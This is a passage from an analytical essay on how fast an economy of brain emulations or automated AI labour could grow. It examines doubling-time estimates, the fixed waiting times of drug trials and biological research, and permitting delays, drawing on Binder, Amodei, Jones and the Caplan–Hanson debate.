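Binder then adds the costs and delays one at a time. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost continuously. Data centres supply the computing for the minds that control the robots. Mining needs twice as much capital, to allow for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels. New buildings take six months on average to become useful after their materials are paid for, and equipment takes one month. Finally, people consume some of the output. The table gives doubling times in months, and each row includes the allowances in the rows above it.

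| Allowance | Plants run today's hours | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, hence the estimate of about one doubling a year. Robots are a small part of the cost, so making their bodies and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time in the middle column only from 11 months to 18. Saving matters more. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people trade consumption now against consumption later, in which they reinvest a little over half. Competing countries or companies might reinvest far more, since whichever saves more soon has the larger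 industrial base.

Binder's calculation is least applicable to ems in its cost of computing. It assumes that each mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a mid-range estimate of what it takes to match a brain's performance. An em has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, which would probably take much more. At 3 × 10^17, the rate implied by Bara's figure for physical work, one em would occupy ten of Binder's servers, which cost $425,000 each including their share of the data centre. It would replace about four workers who together earn $280,000 a year, so its hardware would take 15 years to pay for itself. If computer prices halved every two years, it would take 13 years for that payback time to fall to about two months. Hanson's forecast starts only when ems are cheap enough to hire, but they would have to be far cheaper than that to match Binder's growth rates.

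Today's economy would also need time to change its mix of industries. Binder models that change in a second post, either holding people's consumption at its present level or letting it grow. The model measures the economy's size by electricity output, because everything needs power and the number of power stations grows slowly. If half of output goes to investment, plants run day and night and new capital takes half a year to become useful, electricity output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. In the fastest version, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years. Scrapping existing offices and houses for parts would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use or useless for making machines.

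### Objections to one doubling a year

The calculation assumes full automation. One objection, made in a post that shares *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, is that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder accepts that they show only what is possible, and writes that the economists' forecasts of slow growth amount to a prediction that full automation won't happen. For AI, that prediction depends partly on whether robots will learn to handle soft parts and unfamiliar buildings, while for ems it depends mostly on bodies and the cost of computing.

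Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. Binder argues that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then. If production doubled every year, engineers would have over four years to automate the remaining tasks, and workers would have time to retrain. If it doubled every month, they would have about four months, so the reply is much weaker for Hanson's forecast than for Binder's own.

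The tables also average over goods that take very different times to make. Semiconductors are a small part of the total, but the economy would need many more of them to run the minds that control everything else. The most advanced chips depend on a long chain of specialised equipment, which might expand more slowly than the average factory. Binder answers such concerns by arguing that a small sector can start expanding early and that extra spending can make up for some of the delay. This is plausible for robot bodies, which use much the same parts as cars, but less certain for the newest chips, because one company makes the key machines.

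Binder concedes most of the cost disease objection. Babysitting and singing may become very expensive compared with machines, but the economy in this calculation does not depend on either. Because of this concession, Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Factories, power stations and houses could double every year while GDP grew more slowly.

### One doubling a month

With construction lags included and plants running today's hours, Binder's economy doubles in about 18 months, the same as in Hanson's basic growth model. The agreement is partly luck, since the two calculations have almost nothing in common, but it makes the 18-month forecast harder to dismiss on physical grounds. *The Age of Em* forecasts doublings about twelve times as fast as Binder's rate of one a year.

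In the simplest case, an economy whose capital produces k dollars of new capital per dollar each year, with a delay of τ years before the new capital is ready, grows at the rate g that solves

g = k × e^(−g×τ)

One doubling a month means g is about 8.3. With no delay, each dollar's worth of machines and buildings would have to produce $8.30 of new ones a year after covering its own wear, compared with about $0.79 in Binder's figures for plants that run day and night. With a three-month delay it would have to produce about $67, because the economy would have doubled three times before the new capital was ready. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, one of the fastest large factory projects, and even then the average dollar of materials waited about three months to be put to use. A machine shop may turn out its own mass in goods within weeks, which is part of Hanson's case, but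 an economy also has to copy the steelworks, mines and power lines that supply the shop.

Binder's third post describes savings that would let existing methods double capital somewhat faster than the 2017 tables suggest. Automated plants need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. When capital doubles within a year, equipment that lasts three years is a better buy than equipment that lasts thirty. Older production methods, some from 1947, become attractive again when labour is nearly free because they used more labour and less machinery. These changes bring the doubling time to between four and eight months, and Binder doubts that any method already in use could shorten it much further.

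Forethought's last stage is faster, but it depends on microscopic machines that nobody has built, which would copy themselves in days or weeks, as small organisms do. The note uses fruit flies and rats as evidence that complex things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks, which is slower than an economy that doubled every month.

An engineer who read Binder's third post suggests making everything smaller, which comes closer than any other proposal using familiar technology to a doubling time of a month. Many industrial processes run five times as fast when the equipment is a fifth of the size, and the engineer roughly estimates that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Small equipment would suit ems well, since Hanson expects fast ems to have small bodies. But heat, ovens and electric motors don't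 follow this rule, and houses and power stations have to be full size. The engineer proposes letting the small economy multiply and using part of it to build large things, but nobody has yet worked out how much of the speed advantage would remain.

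## Biological experiments and other research that takes fixed time

Engineers can often speed up a factory by redesigning its machines, but they can't do the same with a patient or a mouse. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, and a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, one cell division would seem to take nearly three years, and a year-long drug trial would seem to take a thousand years. The em's owners would probably pause it until there was something to look at, so little of its labour would be wasted, but the results wouldn't arrive any sooner.

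### Thinking time and waiting time

Amdahl's law, the rule about partly accelerated computer programs that also describes weak links at a σ of 0.5, gives the size of the problem. Suppose waiting takes up a fraction w of a project's duration and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

times as fast. If 90% of the duration is waiting, infinitely fast thinking shortens the project by a tenth. If 10% is waiting, the project runs ten times as fast.

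| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |

Scientists usually plan the next experiment while the current one runs, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. The formula leaves out this overlap. On the other hand, it holds the waiting time fixed, and clever researchers may find ways to shorten it.

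### One drug from target to approval

Waiting times are better documented in drug development than in most research. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein, and search for molecules that change its activity. After tests on cells and animals, Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a foreign counterpart then reviews the results.

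In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated averages for each stage from 2000–2018 data. Because phases often overlap, the table counts the months from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate (2018 dollars) | Patients per trial | Candidates that pass |
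|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12 million | none | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 million | 51 | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 million | 235 | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 million | 630 | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | $3 million | none | 88% |

The stages together take nearly ten years, and only 8.5% of the candidates that enter the first stage reach the market. Developing an approved drug costs about $173 million, including studies after approval. The figure rises to $516 million when the cost of failed candidates is included, and to $879 million when it also includes what investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

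If ems finished the laboratory stage and the FDA review instantly, the human trials would still take 5.8 years, and the whole project would run only 1.7 times as fast. This overstates the speedup, because the laboratory stage includes animal tests, which also take time.

Clinical trials have not become shorter in recent years. The average time from first human trial to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to figures from the health-data company IQVIA reported in Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The averages from Sertkaya and colleagues imply about seven years for the same period. Enrolling patients for a trial took a median of more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), and gaps between trials grew by three months.

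### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is an example of how much of this process AI has shortened so far. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, according to Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years, and a review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts it at three to five.

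After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a press briefing described in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). The company tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers, and then on 71 patients in China, who took it or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on 60 milligrams a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that, to save time, the company then skipped the larger Phase 2 trial that would normally have come next in China.

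Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose on 9 September 2026, according to the company's announcement that month, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, which also reports that the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company's own schedule, which Proffitt sets out, allows about four:

- 26 months to enrol 320 patients
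- 12 months until the last of them finishes a year of treatment
- about 4 months to analyse the results and write the application
- 6 months for the agency's review

Ems could do the analysis and the writing in hours, saving about four months out of 48. The disease determines only the length of the treatment period, which is a year because lung capacity declines slowly. A large trial also has to test for harm. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium in the Phase 2 trial, which was too small to show how common they are.

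Finding patients takes the most time. The schedule averages one new patient per hospital every four months, across about 50 hospitals. Ren and colleagues cite an American rate of 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 people, so a country of 100 million would have about 6,800 new patients a year. Many would be too ill to take part, unwilling, or already in another trial, but the trial needs only 320. If all 320 had started on the first day, the results would have been ready in little more than a year.

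If approval comes as planned in September 2030, the project will have taken nearly 11 years from target to approval. AI sped up the first year and a half. Based on Insilico's figures for ordinary discovery, approval would have come one to two and a half years later without AI.

### The case for a compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a biologist by training, accepts most of these limits but still expects enormous speed-ups. He argues that even when intelligence is abundant, biology is limited by the speed of the physical world, a shortage of clean data, and the complexity of living things, which makes it hard to change one part of a cell and see what that change did. He adds that rules and bureaucracy slow trials on people.

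Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology, rather than slow, routine work. The main example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry this system in their immune defences, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. If nobody was waiting for an experiment during those years, more or better scientists could have developed the tool much sooner. Amodei adds that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and that many successful projects began as cheap side interests.

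Amodei therefore thinks that AI that did everything a biologist does, including directing robots and human assistants in the laboratory, could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These scenarios imply similar average speeds, but one year leaves less time for delays. Each experiment takes some minimum time, and researchers have to repeat some experiments before they learn what they need. Many lines of research can run in parallel, so a long enough period could allow a great deal of progress, but a single year would end before the first few rounds of experiments were over.

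This makes the length of each round decisive. Drugs now take ten years to go from first human trial to approval, so only one generation fits in a decade, however many biologists there are. In a century, human biologists could develop about ten generations, each drawing on results from patients who took the previous one. To match that progress in a decade, each generation would have to take about a year, or later generations would have to depend little on results from earlier ones.

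Amodei thinks a year is possible. Many trials are long because the drugs barely work, and showing that a cancer drug adds a few months of life takes many patients. Drugs with large effects need smaller trials and are approved faster. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But a vaccine against a fast-spreading infection can be tested unusually quickly, because many volunteers in the placebo group soon fall ill. Rentosertib appears to work well for its disease, but its Phase 3 trial still takes a year per patient.

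The CRISPR argument supports the case for ems better than the vaccine argument does. Many copies of the best biologists could read everything, including work outside their field, and look for similar overlooked connections. But nobody knows how many are left to find, and the well-known examples are ones that somebody eventually noticed.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025) models the same question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (He is not Charles Jones, whose weak-link work appeared earlier.) A laboratory has a fixed budget and a list of research tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and every task is essential. The laboratory can move money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still expensive.

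If σ between tasks is 0.5, the rate of progress can rise to at most 1 ÷ u² times its current level, where u is the share of today's spending on tasks the new technology leaves untouched. The weak-link formula gave a limit of 1 ÷ u because it assumed displaced workers stayed idle, whereas here the savings pay for more of the scarce work. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials make up the rest. The first four rows of the table are Jones's cases. The last two apply the same formula to ems, with shares chosen for illustration.

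| What becomes infinitely productive | Spending on untouched tasks | Most that progress could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All non-labour tasks and 25% of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Ems: half of non-labour tasks and 75% of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
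| Ems: half of non-labour tasks and all researchers' tasks | 1/6 | 36 times |

The share of tasks that machines can do therefore matters far more than how well they do each one. Jones replies to Amodei that, with σ at 0.5, a data centre full of geniuses will not make progress ten times as fast if computers can't do more than half of what researchers do.

The two disagree less than this suggests, because Amodei assumes AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. The table's ninefold case for ems, in which people do only the bench work that makes up a quarter of researchers' work, comes close to Amodei's tenfold. They mainly disagree about how many tasks AI would leave to people, and ems would leave fewer than an AI system with uneven skills. AI has not yet taken on a large share of the tasks in drug development. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, made one important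 task vastly faster, but Jones judges that it has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

The value of σ comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), which put it at about 0.5 in the typical field. The study looked at how a team's results depend on its members' abilities, so using the same σ for a scientist and a centrifuge is a guess.

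Jones also points out that bottlenecks occur both within research projects and across them. People who no longer die of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, so a tenfold speed-up in cancer research alone would speed up progress in longevity by much less than tenfold.

Because the model measures progress per dollar, it overstates how much free thinking would speed up biology. A laboratory could spend the savings on more mice, but the mice wouldn't age any faster. Amdahl's law is a better guide than Jones's formula to how soon the first result in a new line of work will arrive, though Jones's formula is better for estimating how many results arrive each year once the work is under way.

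### Ways to wait less

**Running more experiments at once** is the simplest remedy. At a success rate of 8.5%, a company needs about 12 candidates for each approved drug. Most fail early, but by the averages above, testing them one after another would still take nearly 60 years. Companies already test several at once, and an em economy could test thousands. It could also run the phases of a single drug's trials at the same time. By the averages of Sertkaya and colleagues, that would cut human trials from 5.8 years to a little over two.

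The drawback is that companies would run Phase 3 trials on drugs that Phase 1 or 2 would have ruled out. For each approved drug, Phase 3 spending would rise from about $154 million to $714 million, and the number of patients from about 3,300 to 15,000. A rich em economy could cover the spending, but recruiting the patients would be harder, because they have to be biological humans with the right disease, and Amodei's forecast involves hundreds of new lines of treatment at once. Doctors would also have to choose doses without the results that normally guide them.

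**Choosing experiments better** reduces the number of failures. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches the market at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Only 47% passed Phase 1 and 28% passed Phase 2. IQVIA (2026) found that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1 75% of the time over the latest three years. If drugs with that pass rate did no better than others in later phases, their overall chance of reaching the market would be about 11%. The two Phase 1 pass rates come from different data. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so the higher rate suggests that AI helps to avoid harmful molecules, but it doesn't show that AI picks the right targets, which is the usual problem in Phase 2.

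Other measurements are mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, at firms with enough expertise to spot false leads. It also cites a study of natural science papers in which researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5%. Researchers who already publish more may be quicker to adopt AI, and a paper isn't a discovery, so the study is weak evidence about the speed of science. Ems would have the expertise to spot false leads, but on their own they would choose experiments only as well as the best human scientists do.

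**Simulation** would avoid the wait if the model were good enough. Researchers already combine computer models of the body with organs-on-chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ. A 2026 review of these methods, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, cautions that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold over six decades, while computing became far cheaper. The cells in a chip still grow at their own pace, and a model of the body can include only what its makers have learned from experiments. Researchers also have to check its predictions against real patients before anyone relies on it.

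Ems might help more here than AI would. Neuroscientists could study an emulated brain at any speed and restart it from the same state each time, if its owner agreed. That could greatly speed up research on memory or mood. Emulations would help much less with drug research, because they need to model how brain cells signal to one another but may not need to model how every chemical acts on those cells or how the liver processes a drug.

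**Surrogate endpoints** are measurements that change sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. Regulators sometimes grant accelerated approval based on them. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (2026), drugs with accelerated approval complete clinical development about three years sooner, though they may have been easier to test anyway. A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. Surrogates matter most for ageing, where the real outcome takes decades. Proffitt describes how Insilico looks for targets linked to "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body. Researchers would have to wait at least once to see whether a drug that lowers this estimate also lengthens life.

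**Automated laboratories** remove delays caused by human working hours. A laboratory staffed for 40 hours a week is idle three quarters of the time, so robots that never stopped could make the steps that depend on staff about four times as fast. They would not speed up cell growth that already continues overnight. Insilico used an automated laboratory to study TNIK in ageing cells but reported no comparison with an ordinary one. The clearest gain in this area is still the company's own figure for the time needed to find a drug candidate, which fell from two and a half years or more to 12 to 18 months with AI and automation together.

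Together these methods could plausibly cut the time a typical drug takes from ten years to two or three, and to less for drugs with dramatic effects. Most of the time saved would come from overlapping trials and faster enrolment, which depend more on patients, hospitals and regulators than on intelligence.

### Fields with little to wait for

Mathematics involves almost no fixed waiting time. A proof needs no laboratory, and software can check one written in a suitable formal language. Jones expects that superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. Ems would speed up mathematics for the same reason, and very fast ems would be well suited to the long chains of reasoning in proofs.

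Software development involves almost as little waiting, because programmers can test most changes in seconds or minutes. AI research is a less clear case. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how AI research would progress if AI systems did a growing share of it on a fixed stock of computers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The model includes weak links between research tasks but leaves out the computing that experiments use. Training a large model can take months, so this omission probably makes acceleration look easier than it is.

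Fields also differ in how much evidence researchers have to work with. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, where tools such as AlphaFold have plenty of data, with physics, which offers few unexplained results to start from. An em physicist could therefore run out of results to explain even if calculations took no time.

The research that an em economy would need most takes more fixed time than mathematics but less than medicine. Engineers can test a new crane or robot hand in days or weeks, though showing that it lasts for years takes longer. A new chip design would spend months in the factory even if its em designer thought a thousand times as fast as a human, which matters because Hanson's basic model relies on computer prices halving every two years.

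Medicine is less of an obstacle to Hanson's forecast than it first appears, because ems don't get lung disease. Humans would still want cures, and medicine could suffer from cost disease, but ems could build more factories without new drugs. In Hanson's basic model, the economy would double about twice between rentosertib's first Phase 3 dose and the trial's results. If it doubled every month, it would double 12 times during one patient's year of treatment, so almost all of that growth would have to come from making more of what people or ems already knew how to make.

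## Permits, regulation and the pace of institutions

An em economy could keep doubling without new medicines, but it would need new factories, data centres and power lines, which usually require approval before work starts. How long approval takes depends little on how clever the applicant is. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, made this objection to *The Age of Em* in June 2016. The argument that followed is one of the few direct disputes about how fast an em economy could grow.

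### Caplan and Hanson in June 2016

Caplan's review on Econlib disputes Hanson's claim of monthly doubling, which Hanson had defended partly with 3D printers. Some printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half were as quick to make, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if they took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. Caplan replied that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, and that something as simple as zoning could stop such growth. Ems would presumably start in whichever country welcomed them most, but he expected plenty of hurdles even there, especially for a technology that threatened the people in power. He added that natural resources and good locations would run short, and that humans would have to do any crucial task ems were bad at, at their usual speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's yearly growth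 rate, and a short summary on Econlib a few days later says that world output will never double in a year, let alone a month.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same case against farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay the start of both, but people eventually overcame them. Hanson likewise expects regulation to delay the em economy, and *The Age of Em* is mainly about what happens afterwards. Hanson also doubts that such obstacles would last if removing them might quickly let one city or nation dominate the world.

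In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan wrote that doubling world output every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. Caplan put the chance of ems appearing within a century at 1%. Caplan considered one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that, if ems did appear, world output would start doubling monthly, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree.

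The point about a series of bottlenecks is good, and Hanson's historical comparison doesn't resolve it. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took generations, so people could change their laws and customs along the way. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two. Historically, institutions have eventually given way to more productive economies, but for an economy to double every month, they would have to give way within weeks, over and over.

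Caplan's claim about yearly doubling is much weaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked in a comment on the summary which piece of infrastructure could never double within a year, however advanced technology became. Caplan's list doesn't answer this, because it gives no sizes for the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, estimate the size of two of them. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even with no gains in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold. An economy that doubled every 18 months would take ten years to grow that much, and one that doubled every month would take less than seven months.

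The dispute about probability is over what to compare the forecast with. Starting from one in a million, Hanson would need evidence about a million times likelier if the forecast were true than if it were false just to reach even odds. A 3D printer and two past jumps in growth are far weaker evidence than that. But Caplan bases his starting figure on the observation that nearly all fantastic claims are false, which covers perpetual motion machines as well as growth forecasts. Another Econlib reader, Mark Bahner, agreed that a better mousetrap deserves a tiny probability of doubling world output, but asked whether a cheap computer as powerful as a brain does too. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. One in a million is hard to justify for a result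 that standard models predict, even if those models leave out zoning.

Caplan has since bet on a milder version of the question. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if world output has quadrupled from its 2024 level or halved by the end of 2044, and otherwise wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7% a year. The odds favor Caplan's side if the combined chance of the two outcomes is below one in six.

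Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger bet. Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist, and Andrew Ho together staked $240,000 against $60,000 that American output per person will not grow by 15% in any single year before the end of 2033. At these odds, the three people on the other side should think the chance of such growth is above one in five. Both bets concern AI and growth far slower than Hanson's, so neither tests the one-in-a-million figure.

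### How long approval takes now

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they fund or approve it. According to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026), the simplest reviews take days or weeks. An environmental assessment, the middle level, has a legal limit of one year. A full environmental impact statement, for projects likely to have significant effects, has a limit of two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex.

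Federal agencies often take more than two years to finish an environmental impact statement. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, 28% less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). According to a summary from the Council (2025), 39% of the statements finished between 2021 and 2024 took two years or less, and full statements make up about 1% of all environmental reviews.

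Connecting to the electricity grid takes longer still. In the United States, power projects that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years after joining the queue for a connection, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting in such queues, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). A new data centre takes one to three years to plan, permit and build, while the power lines it may need take five to fifteen.

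The table shows how many times the economy would double during each of these waits at Hanson's two speeds. The figure for drug review is the average Sertkaya and colleagues found.

| Step | Time it takes | Doublings meanwhile (one every 18 months) | Doublings meanwhile (one every month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | up to 1 year | 0.7 | 12 |
| FDA review of a new drug | 16 months | 0.9 | 16 |
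| Full environmental impact statement | 2.2 years | 1.5 | 26 |
| Data centre, from plan to completion | 1 to 3 years | 0.7 to 2 | 12 to 36 |
| US power project, from joining the queue | 4.8 years | 3.2 | 58 |
| New power lines | 5 to 15 years | 3 to 10 | 60 to 180 |

Rules account for only part of this time. The Center for Progressive Reform says environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of project delays, and that up to 98% of federal decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. But Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, says permitting is holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of approved and funded projects, though he was promoting a bill to speed up permits at the time.

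Power lines are the clearest case of permits delaying construction. IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* identifies permitting as the primary cause of late transmission projects, particularly in rich countries. But buyers of large transformers now wait up to four years for delivery, twice as long as in 2021, so many lines would still be late even if permits were immediate. This is the kind of series Caplan had in mind, in which removing one bottleneck exposes the next. Ems could ease the transformer shortage, though, by building more factories.

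### Four industries that wait on politics

Some economists think rules matter much more than these waiting times suggest, because many projects never reach the application stage. The economist Eli Dourado argued in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023) that AI could change daily life without raising productivity, as computers and smartphones mostly did. Dourado considers what more intelligence would do for each of four large industries.

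- In housing, the biggest cost in major cities comes from rules on land use, which local politics decides.
- Anyone who wants to build a wind farm, pipeline or mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Better software helps to find oil and design turbines but doesn't shorten the wait.
- American transport has problems that are mostly political. Supersonic flight over the country had been illegal for 50 years, and the government of the day opposed cutting the crews of freight trains by even one person.
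- In health, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, in Dourado's view, because of dysfunction in the industry.

AI would certainly transform the media, which need no permits, but Dourado puts them at about 2% of world output.

Dourado's argument explains well why computers did so little for these industries, but it applies less to an em economy, for a reason Hanson gave in a comment under Caplan's review. Ems would live near subsistence, so most of their output would be the things they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings to house them. They wouldn't need American suburbs to relax their zoning or the FDA to approve a drug. Of Dourado's four industries, they would depend most on energy, which has some of the longest waits in the table. Transport would matter mainly for moving materials. An em economy could therefore grow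 very fast while housing and health care for humans stayed as slow and expensive as Dourado expects.

### Permission once and permission every time

Hanson's reply treats regulation as something an economy gets past once. Some rules do work like that, such as a ban on running ems, which would delay the first em but have no further effect once lifted. Building permits are different because every new factory needs one, so each time an economy doubles its factories, it needs as many new permits as it already has factories.

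Firms can reduce the delay by applying early. If an impact statement takes 2.2 years and the economy doubles every 18 months, they have to apply for 2.8 times as many projects as they are currently starting, which is inconvenient but possible. If the economy doubles every month, they have to apply for almost 90 million times as many, and nobody could identify sites for all those factories.

In the worst case, firms can't apply early, and they pay for a project's machines and materials before the wait begins. The table applies the earlier formula for construction delays to this wait, using Binder's figures for a fully automated economy whose plants run day and night.

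| Wait before any new capital is useful | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120% | 11 months |
| 1 year | 63% | 17 months |
| 2.2 years | 43% | 23 months |
| 4.8 years | 28% | 34 months |
| 10 years | 17% | 4.3 years |

If every machine and building had to wait as long as a project now waits for a full impact statement, growth would still be explosive. Growth would fall just below 30% a year if everything waited as long as an American power project. Delays of today's length therefore don't support Caplan's view that ems could hardly double the world's growth rate, but they would rule out an economy that doubles every month. With a wait of 2.2 years, even machines ten times as productive as Binder's would only shorten the doubling time to about nine months.

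These figures assume that agencies can handle any number of applications. If the number of officials stayed the same while applications doubled every year or two, the queue would keep getting longer, and growth would depend on how fast the officials worked. One approval can cover many projects, though. American agencies already conduct programmatic reviews, which study the effects of a whole policy instead of one site. A government that wanted em factories could approve a standard design, or a whole district, and let firms build under that approval as often as they liked.

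### Whether one place would break ranks

Hanson also argues that some government would do this because the reward would be so large. A place that produced 1% of world output and doubled its output every month would match the rest of the world in less than seven months. If its output doubled every 18 months, it would take about ten years, giving other governments time to copy it, tax it or try to stop it.

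China, which began opening special economic zones with looser rules for business around 1980, is a partial precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu cite its later growth of about 10% a year, and up to 15% in some years, as evidence that an economy can add capital quickly. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years. China grew this fast with human workers, who would not limit an em economy in the same way.

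Differences between American states have had a smaller effect. A paper from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee reports that Texas, which offers new power plants a basic form of grid access, connects them about two years faster than the rest of the country. Some firms avoid the grid altogether. Quartz (2026) reports that data centre developers, mainly in the United States, are planning many gas-fired power plants on their own sites. When electricity is valuable enough, firms find ways to cut years off the wait, but they can't eliminate it.

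Hanson's *The World Forager Elite*, published on Overcoming Bias four years after the exchange with Caplan, makes a strong case against relying on competition between governments. It asks why American hostility to nuclear power and new kinds of aircraft held back both technologies worldwide, when dozens of other countries could have gained by going ahead. Hanson argues that elites around the world talk to one another and settle on a view, and that regulators follow it because they would be blamed more for a failure if they had acted alone. As a result, policy varies more over time than between countries. For example, many people expected China to allow human cloning, but it did not. Hanson thinks this conformity might fade among ems, whose values would be less like those of rich people today, but the first em factories would need permission from human governments.

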